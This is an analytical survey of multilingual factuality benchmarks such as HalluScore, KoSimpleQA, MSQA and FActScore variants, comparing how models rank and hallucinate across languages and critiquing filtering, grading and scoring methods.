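In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested whether 29 models' scores on translated MMLU questions predict their scores on seven locally written tests. They used 2,800 questions from Global-MMLU's annotated sample, in English and in DeepL translations into Estonian, Lithuanian, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. About a hundred were missing in Norwegian, leaving 16,701 items across the six languages.

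The first measure was Kendall's tau, which shows how similarly two tests rank the models. It is 1 if the tests order every pair of models the same way and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. A value of 0.89 means the tests agree on about 94% of pairs, and 0.51 means they agree on about 76%.

High agreement might mean only that strong models do well on everything. To check this, Thellmann and colleagues first predicted each local score from the model's size, as a proxy for general strength, and its score on Belebele, a reading test in the same language, as a proxy for language skill. They then added the translated MMLU score to see whether the prediction improved. An improvement would mean that the translated exam contained information about local performance beyond what size and language skill provided.

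| Locally written test | Kendall's tau | Extra variation explained | Evidence that translation adds information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 12.8% | robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4% | robust |
| INCLUDE exam questions, Lithuanian | 0.87 | 7.6% | robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4.1% | robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 0.9% | marginal |
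| INCLUDE exam questions, Estonian | 0.72 | 5.9% | marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 0.51 | 3.5% | none |

For the Estonian school exams, size and reading skill already explained 95.4% of the variation between models, so the extra 2.4% in the third column is about half of what remained. The figure for SwedishFacts is larger but so uncertain that the true value could be zero. The broad pattern was the same when the team also accounted for each model's score on the English questions.

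Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated exam predicts scores on a local test best when the local test covers similar subjects, as school and university exams do, and less well when the local test asks about local facts. However, the translated exam still helped to predict scores on the Norwegian quiz, even though annotators marked 75 of 100 sampled questions from that quiz as culture-specific.

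SwedishFacts is the most relevant comparison for factuality benchmarks, which often ask for short answers, but it is the hardest to interpret. It was the only test in the study without multiple-choice options, so the weak relationship may come from the format rather than the Swedish content, as Thellmann and colleagues acknowledge.

Its subject matter is also narrow. About 1,190 of the questions concern the hosts of one Swedish radio programme, and the rest are about sports. One asks which brand of bicycle a certain man rides in a long-distance race. MMLU scores might predict knowledge of American radio guests just as badly, in which case the problem would be the obscurity of the questions rather than their local subject matter.

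The study also provides little evidence about languages with poor translation tools, since all five of its languages are European and supported by DeepL. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) examined the collection that supplied four of the five translations and found that quality fell as texts got longer. That is mildly encouraging for SimpleQA-style tests, whose questions are short, but the audit relied almost entirely on automatic checks.

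### Rankings on newer local questions

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a locally written test with more recent models, shows larger changes in ranking than MultiLoKo did. Native speakers wrote its 1,064 short questions in 11 languages, including Thai, Malay and Indonesian but not Arabic, Hindi or Swahili. Among the models compared, a version of Qwen3.5 fell from second on SimpleQA to eighth on MSQA, while GPT-5.2 rose from seventh to third. Rankings on the Korean benchmark also differ from the English rankings.

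These results don't contradict MultiLoKo, which compared local questions with translated ones in the same languages. SimpleQA's questions are in English, so moving from SimpleQA to MSQA changes both the subject and the language. The larger changes may also reflect how close the models' scores are.

MSQA marks answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, as SimpleQA does, and its F-score can still reward guessing even though the questions are written locally. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest share of wrong answers, at 22%, and declined to answer 39% of the time, but it ranked seventh of 21 models by F-score. GPT-5.5 ranked second, although it answered 43% of the questions incorrectly and almost never declined.

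Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all the answers and also came first, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. It had reference answers to compare them with, which limits the room for bias towards its own answers.

### Agreement with users' judgements

People often argue for locally written questions by claiming that the results match people's opinions of models better than results from translated questions do. Wu and colleagues compared the rankings of 30 models on various tests with their rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. Rankings on CMMLU, a locally written Chinese exam, had a correlation of 0.68 with the Chinese votes, compared with 0.47 for a machine translation of MMLU and 0.49 for Global-MMLU's human translation.

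This result comes from one local benchmark in one language and still needs repeating in others. With 30 models, the margins of error run from roughly 0.4 to 0.8 for CMMLU and from 0.1 to 0.7 for the machine translation. Both tests used the same models, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than it looks from those ranges.

Some translated tests matched the Chinese votes better than CMMLU did. The correlation was 0.82 for ARC, a set of science questions, and 0.86 for the mathematics test MGSM. Wu and colleagues attribute this to reasoning skills that depend little on language. The subject of a test seems to affect its agreement with voters at least as much as where its questions came from.

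*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that scores on even a locally written test can differ from user preferences. Versions of models that reason at length before answering scored much higher than their ordinary versions on INCLUDE's local exam questions, but users' votes did not show a matching preference for them.

Votes are also a poor standard for factual accuracy. Between 30% and 45% of the requests Wu and colleagues sampled from Chatbot Arena and a similar collection were for help with writing. A visitor who asks about local history and doesn't know the answer may vote for the more fluent reply, even if its dates are wrong.

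## Results from benchmarks written in Arabic, Korean and other under-tested languages

Models do badly on most factuality benchmarks written by teams outside the English-speaking world. This is partly because the models have gaps in their knowledge, and partly because many of the teams kept the questions that models had already got wrong.

### HalluScore

Just under half of HalluScore's 827 Arabic questions are labelled as plain knowledge questions, many of them obscure, such as what the payment a pearl diver received in the middle of the season was called. Other questions contain a false assumption. One asks which year the singer Mohammed Abdu performed with Umm Kulthum, but the two never performed together. The set also has riddles, 37 calculations and some questions about grammar and poetic metre, so it tests more than memory for facts.

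Alansari and Luqman started with 1,500 questions and removed 347 that were ambiguous, duplicated or poorly sourced. They tested the remaining 1,153 on the same 17 models that they later evaluated, and kept only the 327 questions on which at least three models hallucinated. They then added 500 new questions without testing them on any model first, but based them on the kinds of question that had caused hallucinations.

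Human annotators counted an answer as a factual hallucination if the model confidently stated something false, so they didn't count "I don't know" or hesitant wrong answers. The percentages below are shares of all questions, so they aren't comparable with AA-Omniscience's hallucination rates. The four models marked with an asterisk were built for Arabic.

| Model | All 827 questions | 308 questions on Arab culture | Difference |
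|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 33.4% | +8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 33.0% | 45.5% | +12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 47.1% | +5.9 |
| Grok 4 | 65.4% | 79.2% | +13.8 |
| Allam* | 68.7% | 69.2% | +0.5 |
| Fanar* | 79.3% | 84.1% | +4.8 |
| o3 | 80.1% | 86.4% | +6.3 |
| Jais* | 80.4% | 76.0% | −4.4 |
| Noon* | 85.0% | 88.6% | +3.6 |

GPT-5 hallucinated on a third of the cultural questions and about a fifth of the others. o3 did about as badly as Jais, which has 6.7 billion parameters, even though o3 was one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models at the time and the smaller o4-mini hallucinated on only 46% of questions. o3 also gave the shortest answers of any model, at about five words, so something in the set-up may have gone wrong.

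Another column in the results is mislabelled. It gives the rate of partial hallucinations (correct answers with an invented detail added) as 0.00% to 0.04%, but a single answer out of 827 is already 0.12%. The figures must be proportions, so the real range is about 0% to 4%.

Small changes in wording also affected the answers. Some models correctly answered that cracking your fingers doesn't cause disease, but suggested a link when the question named arthritis.

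### What the filter does to the rates

GPT-5's 25% is not its chance of answering an ordinary Arabic question falsely, because the benchmark's questions were selected by how often the tested models hallucinated on them. The filter discarded 826 of the original 1,153 questions because at most two of the 17 models had hallucinated on each, so the average rate on those questions was at most 12%. The 17 models average 58% on the final benchmark. If they also average 58% on the 327 surviving questions, their average on the original set was between 16% and 25%, and the filtering more than doubled the apparent rate.

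The rates can't be compared with English ones either, even if the same filter is applied in English. Suppose a team writes 1,000 questions in each language. In English, 850 are easy enough that every model gets them right, and models hallucinate on 60% of the other 150. In Arabic, 600 are easy, and models hallucinate on 60% of the other 400. Across all 1,000 questions, the hallucination rate is 9% in English and 24% in Arabic, but both benchmarks report 60% because the filter removes the easy questions. The difference between the languages shows only in the number of questions left, which leaderboard readers don't see.

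Most teams that write short factual questions filter them in some way, but by different rules:

| Benchmark | Models used as a filter | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (English) | four from OpenAI | keep if at least one fails |
| HalluScore (Arabic), 327 of 827 questions | all 17 evaluated models | keep if at least three hallucinate |
| KoSimpleQA (Korean) | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Korean model | keep if at least one fails |
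| MSQA (11 languages) | GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao | people review questions that models often get right |
| HardMultiQA (Russian) | Yandex's own and others | editors may make a question harder if all succeed |
| IndQA (Indian languages) | OpenAI's strongest | keep if most fail |

Low scores on these benchmarks are partly by design. The benchmarks can still rank models if the filter used to choose questions didn't single out some of them. HalluScore's filter used all 17 models it evaluated, which makes the benchmark fairer to them than one filtered with a single company's models. Newer models have a small advantage over those 17 because their mistakes weren't used to choose the questions.

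### Why the Korean ranking reversed

There are two versions of KoSimpleQA. The first, from October 2025, has 1,000 questions, and a later one has 938. Workers on two Korean crowdsourcing platforms wrote the questions, and each platform's workers checked the other's. The subjects range from traditional holidays to television variety shows. Ko and colleagues ran the same models on KoSimpleQA and on the English SimpleQA. These are the shares of right answers for six of the larger models in the first version:

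| Model | Developer | KoSimpleQA | English SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCX SEED 14B | Naver (Korea) | 33.7% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 29.5% | 9.5% |
| Kanana 1.5 8B | Kakao (Korea) | 29.3% | 3.6% |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | LG (Korea) | 28.8% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 19.2% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 11.1% | 5.7% |

Of the six models, the one that ranks best in Korean ranks worst in English. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.54, on a scale from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones. Two unrelated rankings of six models would have a correlation at least this far from zero about 30% of the time, so this correlation alone is weak evidence that models which do better in Korean tend to do worse in English.

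The models' origin may explain the reversal in rankings between the Korean and English tests. The three Korean models average 31% in Korean and 4% in English, while the three foreign models average 20% and 9%. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six models, 11 swap order between the two tests, and seven of those 11 pair a Korean model with a foreign one.

If mixing Korean and foreign models causes the reversal, the reversal should disappear within each group. It does when all the tested models are included, with a correlation of 0.94 among the 12 multilingual models and 0.83 among the nine Korean ones. This test is weak because each group includes very small models that do badly in any language. Among just the three large foreign models, Gemma and Llama change places but Qwen stays last. The order of the three large Korean models reverses completely, although Kanana and EXAONE are only half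 a point apart in Korean. The mixture explains most of the reversal, but perhaps not all of it.

The Russian results follow the same pattern. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* compares six base models on WikiWebFacts, HardMultiQA and the English test TriviaQA. Yandex developed the first two models in the table.

| Model | WikiWebFacts | HardMultiQA | TriviaQA (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation 80B | 86.5% | 67.9% | 79.0% |
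| Alice AI LLM 235B | 86.2% | 65.9% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.2% | 65.4% | 89.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72.8% | 54.5% | 89.8% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 70.2% | 48.6% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 62.4% | 47.2% | 71.4% |

Yandex's new model ranks first of six models in Russian and fifth in English. The correlation between WikiWebFacts and TriviaQA is 0.2 across all six models and 0.8 across the four from companies other than Yandex, although four models is a very small sample.

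MSQA provides a third check, testing 21 models, none of them Korean, on native questions in both English and Korean. The models' English and Korean rankings have a correlation of 0.78. The correlation between their English and Chinese rankings is lower, at 0.54, and 14 of the 21 models are from Chinese developers. One version of Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, rises from ninth in English to second in Chinese. Some of the drop in correlation is due to a strange result for Claude Opus 4.7, without which the English-Chinese correlation is 0.69.

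Model rankings in MultiLoKo stayed close to the English ranking because it tested general multilingual models and averaged their scores over many languages, so a model could not rank higher just by being strong in the language it was built for. An English ranking is therefore useful to a company choosing among the big international models, but not to someone deciding whether to use a Korean model in Korea, because that model would rank near the bottom in English.

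Naver helped build KoSimpleQA and also made the top-scoring model, as Yandex did in Russian. KoSimpleQA's filter worked against Naver, because one of the four models whose failures qualified a question was Naver's own HCX-005. Yandex used its own search results to pick encyclopedia topics, which suits Russian users but may also favor a model trained by Yandex.

### What the Korean ranking leaves out

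A ranking by right answers also does not show how often models decline to answer. Llama 3.1 70B leads the six models in English even though it abstained on 65.3% of the questions, but it abstained on only 15.3% of the Korean ones. It gave 22 wrong answers per 100 questions in English and about 66 in Korean. Its hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines the term, was 25% in English and 81% in Korean.

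The two tests contain different questions, so the change might come from the subject matter. To check this, Ko and colleagues translated the Korean questions into English for the later version. Llama got more of the same questions right in English and also declined more often, so the language of a question evidently affects how often it declines.

The size of the effect depends on the marking rules. The later version counts vague replies, and false claims that no record exists, as wrong rather than as abstentions. Llama's abstention rate in Korean fell from 15.3% to 0.2% in that version. The question set also changed, but the stricter rule is the most likely reason for the drop.

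Naver's model changes in a similar way when the questions are in English, its weaker language. In the later version, HCX SEED 14B answers 31.6% of the Korean questions correctly and declines to answer 6.1%. On the English translations, it answers 8.5% correctly and declines 44.9%. When the model reasons at length before answering, its English score rises 6.8 points to 15.3%, while its Korean score rises only 2.4 points. Ko and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model express knowledge it has but can't readily produce in its weaker language.

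But reasoning also reduced the model's abstention rate in English to 0.6%. With reasoning on, the model gave about 7 more right answers and over 37 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Some of the extra right answers could be lucky guesses. A user who asked this model about Korea in English would get far more false answers with reasoning on.

### Why the Arabic models trail

All four Arabic models finished in the bottom five on HalluScore, whereas models built for Korean and Russian do well on benchmarks in their own languages. The obvious difference is size. None of the Arabic models has more than nine billion parameters, and HalluScore ranked them alongside GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. KoSimpleQA's rankings, by contrast, included no closed models and none larger than 70 billion parameters.

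*AraDynFact* (Iacobacci, Altam and colleagues, 2026) compares models of similar size. The researchers had a language model break nearly 60,000 Arabic Wikipedia articles on the Middle East into about 10 million single facts, then write some 340,000 questions from those facts. They tested 17 models on a random sample of about 13,000 questions and did not filter out the ones models answered correctly.

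On the easiest one-fact questions, five Arabic-focused models with seven to nine billion parameters averaged 31%, while three general models with eight billion parameters averaged 23%. Fanar, one of the Arabic-focused models, scored 34%, beating the 31% of Qwen3 32B, which is more than three times its size. However, Llama 3.3 70B scored 39%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored highest at 42%. Training for Arabic seems to help about as much as a moderate increase in size, but not nearly enough to match a leading model.

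Qwen3-235B did every step of AraDynFact, including the grading, and no person checked the questions. A bias toward other Qwen models would make the Arabic models look worse, so it can't explain their lead over models of similar size. The low scores also show that filtering for difficult questions isn't the only reason models fail in Arabic. But Iacobacci and colleagues mark an answer wrong if it leaves out any key fact, which lowers scores on questions with longer answers.

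Arabic models also did relatively better on HalluScore's cultural questions. On average, hallucination rates on these questions were about 1 point higher than on the whole benchmark for the four Arabic models, and 12 points higher for the 13 others. A model that already hallucinates on 80% of questions has less room to get worse, so it is fairer to compare models with similar overall rates. Grok 4 and Allam are within four points of each other overall, as are o3 and Jais. In both pairs, the Arabic model did better on the cultural questions relative to its overall rate. Allam ranks 13th overall but joint eighth on the cultural questions.

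The trick questions also lower the Arabic models' scores. Jais hallucinated on 91% of the questions meant to mislead, compared with about 73% of the rest. Rejecting a false assumption takes more than knowledge of Arab history. Alansari and Luqman note that Allam performed about as well as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on their earlier, less adversarial benchmark.

### MSQA's eleven languages

MSQA covers English, Chinese, Portuguese, Thai, Russian, Korean, French, Japanese, Malay, Indonesian and Spanish. The question writers used sources in each language, including encyclopedias, government sites, dictionaries, regional forums and pages on folklore. Every answer had to have been settled by the end of 2023. Reviewers looked for a second or third source where they could.

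Chen and colleagues asked each of 21 models every question five times. The table shows F-scores for five of the models, and the last row gives the average for all 21.

| Model | All | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Malay | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 74.9 | 56.8 | 52.8 | 73.9 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 44.5 | 48.0 | 62.4 | 51.8 | 58.5 |
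| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.8 | 62.1 | 43.9 | 35.5 | 56.4 | 39.6 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.0 | 58.4 | 11.3 | 42.0 | 62.8 | 39.1 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 40.4 | 47.7 | 34.9 | 16.9 | 31.7 | 25.6 | 39.3 |
| Average of 21 models | | 51.9 | 40.3 | 26.7 | 38.3 | 34.5 | 36.9 |

Models did worst in Japanese, which has far more text online than Malay. They averaged 53.7 in Portuguese, higher than in English. Chen and colleagues explain that the Portuguese and Thai questions are easier on average, and that the Japanese set has more questions about history and belief systems. The scores therefore can't show which language a model is most reliable in. Comparing models within one language is safer, but most languages have only 80 to 95 questions, so small differences may be noise.

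Claude Opus 4.7's scores in Chinese and Thai are the strangest in the table. Chen and colleagues treat them as a collapse in cultural coverage, but a loss of knowledge seems unlikely because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44 and 51 in those languages. The newer model declined to answer more than twice as often as the older one overall, and it would get the same scores if those refusals were concentrated in a few languages. A low F-score doesn't show whether a model declines to answer in Thai or invents an answer, a difference that matters greatly to users.

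Human checkers agreed with the AI grader on 98% of 600 answers. The sample covered nine languages but not Chinese, so the grader could still have problems with Chinese answers.

Some models also rank lower on MSQA than on Chinese SimpleQA. A version of Doubao drops from third to seventh, which fits the home advantage described above, since most of MSQA isn't in Chinese.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues translated the MSQA questions into English, and the score rose from 21.1 to 25.5. Jiang and colleagues had found the opposite on most local questions in KoLasSimpleQA. The rise on MSQA is surprising because a search found direct English evidence for only 43 of its 913 non-English questions. Asking in English may help models use facts they learned in another language, or the search may have missed relevant English pages.

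Web search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and the smallest Doubao model by only four to five points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained nothing. Obscure local facts are often on pages that search engines index poorly, and a model can also fail to use a page it has found. Even when models reported more than 90% confidence, most were right only 20% to 50% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also report a small test of whether local training helps when models are the same size. CroissantLLM, a French-oriented model with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 13.1% on the French questions, and Qwen3-1.7B scored 3.6%. The French set has only 84 questions, so the models answered 11 and 3 correctly. This result agrees with the Korean and Arabic comparisons, but wouldn't be convincing on its own.

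### Spotting false answers in Persian and Bengali

The main Persian and Bengali benchmarks require a model to judge whether a given answer is true, so they measure how well the model detects false statements, not how often it makes them.

*PerHalluEval* (Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) uses 4,000 questions and 4,000 news summaries from existing Persian datasets. Three language models wrote false versions of each correct answer or summary. GPT-4o then selected the version it rated most believable, to make the test hard by keeping the falsehoods most likely to fool a model. Three annotators checked every item.

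On the questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected only 43.4% of the false answers. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 81.3% of them, but also more than half of the true ones. The Persian model Dorna2 accepted 96.7% of the true answers but rejected only 4.4% of the false ones. The average of those two figures is about 50%, which is what a model would get by accepting every answer. Most models did much better on summaries, where they could read the original article, and the first version of Dorna scored highest on these.

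Hosseini and colleagues compared performance on questions about Persian culture with performance on questions about other subjects, and both sets were in Persian. They report no significant difference "between Persian and English", but their comparison provides no evidence about English.

*BenHalluEval* (Adib, Sani and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test in Bengali, with 12,000 false answers from GPT-5.4. A model's score is the average of the share of true answers it rejects and the share of false answers it accepts, so lower is better, and 50% is no better than chance. Across seven models and four tasks, scores ranged from 7.7% to 55.4%. GPT-4.1 mini did best on ordinary questions, with 15.6%. TigerLLM, a nine-billion-parameter model built for Bengali, came second with 28.3%, ahead of several larger models.

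Adib and colleagues had three models, with 9 to 14 billion parameters, answer an existing set of 2,509 Bengali questions from memory. The models got between 22% and 34% right. For the main test, Adib and colleagues drew 1,000 questions at random from those that all three had answered wrongly. The first scores are more informative about factual recall than the main results because they cover the whole set. The models in the main test could also read the relevant passage, so their errors don't measure what they remember.

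Several models improved when the questions were in the mixture of Bengali and English that people type in Latin letters. Qwen2.5 32B's score, where lower is better, fell from 46.9% to 24.0%. Adib and colleagues suggest that Latin script lets models draw on their stronger English. A simpler possibility is that a model could have used the script as a clue, because the true answers in this task stayed in Bengali script while the false ones were in Latin letters. Qwen's biggest gain was in catching false answers, where its error rate fell from 65.8% to 30.6%, and Gemma showed the same pattern. A fair test would put all the answers in one script.

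### Indian languages without a difficulty filter

BHRAM-IL's questions in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia were kept whether or not a model could answer them. Terdalkar and colleagues tested 14 open models on about 10,000 questions, including the English versions, and report an overall score of 0.23 out of 1. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, reached 0.44 with English instructions. These scores average exact-match accuracy with other measures, for tasks such as putting words in order and finding names in a sentence, so the 0.23 doesn't mean that models hallucinated on 77% of factual questions.

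The results also depend heavily on the scoring rules. When Terdalkar and colleagues gave credit for right answers in the wrong language and for near matches in spelling, the overall score rose from 0.23 to 0.385. Models often replied in the wrong language, usually English. With English instructions, this happened in 22% to 47% of replies, depending on the model. Instructions in the language of the question reduced the problem for most models but tended to lower accuracy slightly.

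One category asks questions that have no valid answer, such as who the prime minister of Gujarat is, when Indian states have chief ministers. Models averaged 0.57 on these questions in English but about 0.38 in the Indian languages. Because the questions are the same in each language, this is better evidence of a language gap than anything in HalluScore. However, most of the machine translations went unchecked, and a false premise that depends on one precise word could easily be lost in translation.

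*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) is a larger successor to a 2024 benchmark that had 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in English and 19 Indian languages. It reports that results on the 2024 benchmark were better in English than in every other language. Manipuri, Odia and Urdu had the lowest scores. Llama 3.1 405B graded the answers, and if it is weaker in Manipuri than in English, some of the gap may come from the grading.

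## Estimates of hallucination in long answers across languages

Most benchmarks described so far ask for one fact at a time. People also ask chatbots for explanations and biographies, which can contain dozens of statements, some true and some false. According to *MAD-Fact* (2025), most tests of long answers are in English, and even Chinese has very few.

Researchers have tried to make up for the shortage of factuality benchmarks with automatic estimates of hallucination, but their results conflict. One study of 30 languages found no link between how often models hallucinate in a language and how much digital text it has. Another study, of 19 languages, found that models hallucinate more in low-resource languages.

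### Splitting an answer into claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the most widely used method. A language model first splits an answer into short claims, each containing one piece of information. A program then finds relevant passages in a reference source, usually Wikipedia, and a model judges whether they support each claim. The FActScore is the share of claims the source supports.

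The sentence "Wangari Maathai was born in Nyeri in 1940 and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2006" contains four claims: the birthplace, the birth year, the prize and the year of the prize. Maathai won in 2004, so three of the four claims are right and the sentence's FActScore is 75%.

Human annotators first applied the method to English biographies of 183 people. ChatGPT scored 58% overall, ranging from 80% for the best-documented people to 16% for the most obscure. Claims near the end of an answer were less accurate than those at the start, so a model can raise its score by writing less. The score excludes requests that the model declines.

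A true claim also counts against the model if the source doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from the search engine PerplexityAI. Annotators had rejected seven of them only after reading the whole page, often because they expected the page to mention the fact if it were true. That inference is reasonable for a long English article but not for a three-paragraph Swahili one.

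### How thin articles lower the score

If the article never supports a false claim, the measured score is the share of claims that are true multiplied by the share of true claims that the article covers. A model whose claims are 80% true would score 76% against an English article that covers 95% of the true claims and 48% against a Bengali article that covers 60%, a 28-point gap due entirely to the articles' coverage.

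Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured this distortion in *Multi-FAct*. They took biographies that people had already scored, replaced the English reference article with a translated article from another language's Wikipedia, and compared the new scores with the human ones. The error was fairly small for French, Spanish and German and larger for Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic. It shrank steadily as the articles got longer. Swahili articles are especially short. Even the longest averaged 866 words, while the English articles on the same people averaged about 5,000.

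Shafayat and colleagues translated every answer into English and checked it against English Wikipedia for their main comparison, although combining articles from several European languages removed most of the error. GPT-4's biographies of national leaders scored 62% in both English and Swahili, 58% in Bengali, and 49% in Chinese and Korean. The Bengali answers were shorter, so they contained fewer correct facts despite the similar score. GPT-3.5 had scored only 12% in Bengali, so such gaps can change quickly from one model to the next.

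English Wikipedia has no article on many local politicians, so checking answers against it works only for people who are known abroad. Sources in local languages are scarce too. *FactNet* (2026), a database of facts and the Wikipedia evidence for them, covers 316 languages. Of these, 151 have fewer than 10,000 articles each, and together they supply only 2.9% of the evidence.

Kim, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, hired native speakers to check biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. Letting the checkers search all of Wikipedia in their language, instead of one page, raised the biographies' scores by about 3 points on average. In a separate test, the checkers could also search the internet, and the team treated those judgements as correct. Compared against them, Bengali Wikipedia was less reliable for checking facts than English Wikipedia for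 every group of people tested, including Bengali people.

These annotators also recorded failures that a FActScore leaves out. Each model received 100 requests per language:

| Model and language | Relevant biography | Irrelevant text | Declined | FActScore of the relevant ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 72 | 1 | 27 | 87% |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 63 | 8 | 29 | 78% |
| GPT-4, Bengali | 68 | 29 | 3 | 74% |
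| Gemini Pro, Spanish | 62 | 27 | 11 | 71% |
| Gemini Pro, Bengali | 60 | 40 | 0 | 61% |

GPT-4's FActScore was 12 points lower in Bengali than in Spanish. The larger difference was in the requests that FActScore leaves out, which GPT-4 nearly always declined in Spanish but nearly always answered with something irrelevant in Bengali.

### Biographies in 19 languages

*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) found more hallucination in low-resource languages. The researchers asked six open models from 2024 for biographies of 485 people, then used Mistral 7B, a small model, to split the answers into claims and check them. They scored each answer twice, once in English translation against English Wikipedia and once in its original language against that language's Wikipedia. The table shows average FActScores for all six models and for Llama 3 70B alone.

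| Languages | Six models, English Wikipedia | Six models, own Wikipedia | Llama 3 70B, English Wikipedia | Llama 3 70B, own Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 70.3% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| High-resource, such as French | 69.3% | 58.5% | 68.6% | 56.0% |
| Medium-resource, such as Hindi | 61.3% | 47.8% | 68.1% | 51.5% |
| Low-resource, such as Tamil | 47.6% | 44.4% | 67.4% | 49.8% |

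Llama 3 70B's answers in the low-resource languages were as accurate as its English answers when checked against English Wikipedia, but scored 17 points lower than the English answers when checked against the local Wikipedias. The model's knowledge can't explain that gap, because both checks used the same answers.

Thin articles and Mistral's weaker ability in these languages are both possible causes, and they may compound each other. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested fact-checking models in English, German, Greek and Romanian, and found that damaged evidence reduced their accuracy more in the lower-resource languages. Translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English recovered much of the lost accuracy.

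Some of the gap remains for other models even with English Wikipedia. Aya 35B, from the Canadian company Cohere, fell from 75% in English to 28% in the five low-resource languages, none of which Cohere lists as supported. Qwen2 72B held steady through the medium-resource languages, then dropped from 72% to 57% in the low-resource ones. In NaijaFacts, asking in Yorùbá similarly hurt some models' performance much more than others'.

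The size of this remaining gap is uncertain, partly because all 485 people are famous enough to have articles in all 19 languages, and many are American. The results are therefore weak evidence of how models perform on the people Tamil or Swahili speakers are most likely to ask about.

The team also discarded answers in the wrong language, which left few in Malay and Javanese. Finally, the scoring penalizes short answers. Answers in low-resource languages averaged 34 claims, against 82 in English, so more of them probably fell under the ten-claim limit. The formula as printed would cut a ten-claim answer's score by 59% and leave an eleven-claim answer's score unchanged, which looks like a misprint.

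The English row gives an idea of the noise. English answers need no translation and can be checked against only one Wikipedia, yet the average number of claims was 82 in one set-up and 103 in the other. Chataigner and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't give a perfect score even to English Wikipedia articles checked against themselves.

### A detector for 30 languages

Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, used randomly chosen articles from the Wikipedias of 30 languages instead of biographies. GPT-4 wrote up to two questions about each article, 51,133 in total, and eleven open models with at most nine billion parameters answered them.

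The team then trained a detector to flag hallucinated tokens (words or word fragments) in each answer, given the opening section of its article. The training data was a set of about 30,000 English passages with inserted errors, machine-translated into the 30 languages.

A detector flags some correct text and misses some errors, so ul Islam and colleagues adjusted its counts. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that really are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. Their estimate for each language is

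hallucination rate = (precision × flagged tokens) / (recall × all tokens).

If the detector flags 100 of 1,000 tokens with 80% precision, 80 of the flagged tokens are hallucinated. If its recall is 50%, those 80 are half of all the hallucinated tokens, so the total is 160 and the rate is 16%. This rate is a share of all the text a model writes, so it isn't comparable with AA-Omniscience's.

Averaged over the languages, the models' hallucination rates ranged from 7% to 12%. Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, had the lowest rate, at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8%. Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. Models wrote longer answers in the languages they handled better, so those answers contained more hallucinated text in total.

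Smaller models generally hallucinated more. So did models that support more languages, though the reported correlation (0.88, with a p-value of 0.049) implies only five data points.

### Why Hebrew came last

To estimate the detector's precision and recall, ul Islam and colleagues built a test set called mFAVA. GPT-4 answered 300 questions in each language and then inserted errors into its own answers, such as wrong names and invented events. The detector found 33% of the inserted errors in Hebrew and 69% in Sindhi. The formula multiplies the flagged share by precision divided by recall, which is about 2.5 for Hebrew and 1.2 for Sindhi.

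Undoing the correction shows that the detector flagged roughly 6.7% of the Hebrew text and 4.9% of the Sindhi. The gap between the highest and lowest languages is less than 2 points before the correction and 11 points after it. The correction may be right, since a detector that misses two thirds of errors needs a large one. But Hebrew's last place in the ranking depends on whether the detector misses models' natural errors in Hebrew as often as it misses GPT-4's artificial ones, which nobody has checked.

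People marked the errors in five high-resource languages only: Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Their labels change the multiplier:

| Language | Multiplier from GPT-4's labels | Multiplier from human labels | Change in the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.25 | 1.39 | +11% |
| Turkish | 1.07 | 1.19 | +11% |
| Chinese | 1.21 | 1.31 | +8% |
| Russian | 1.08 | 0.92 | −15% |
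| German | 1.04 | 0.79 | −25% |
| Hebrew | 2.51 | none | unknown |
| Sindhi | 1.18 | none | unknown |

Switching to human labels lowers the German rate by about a third relative to the Arabic rate, which is enough to change the ranking of languages with similar rates.

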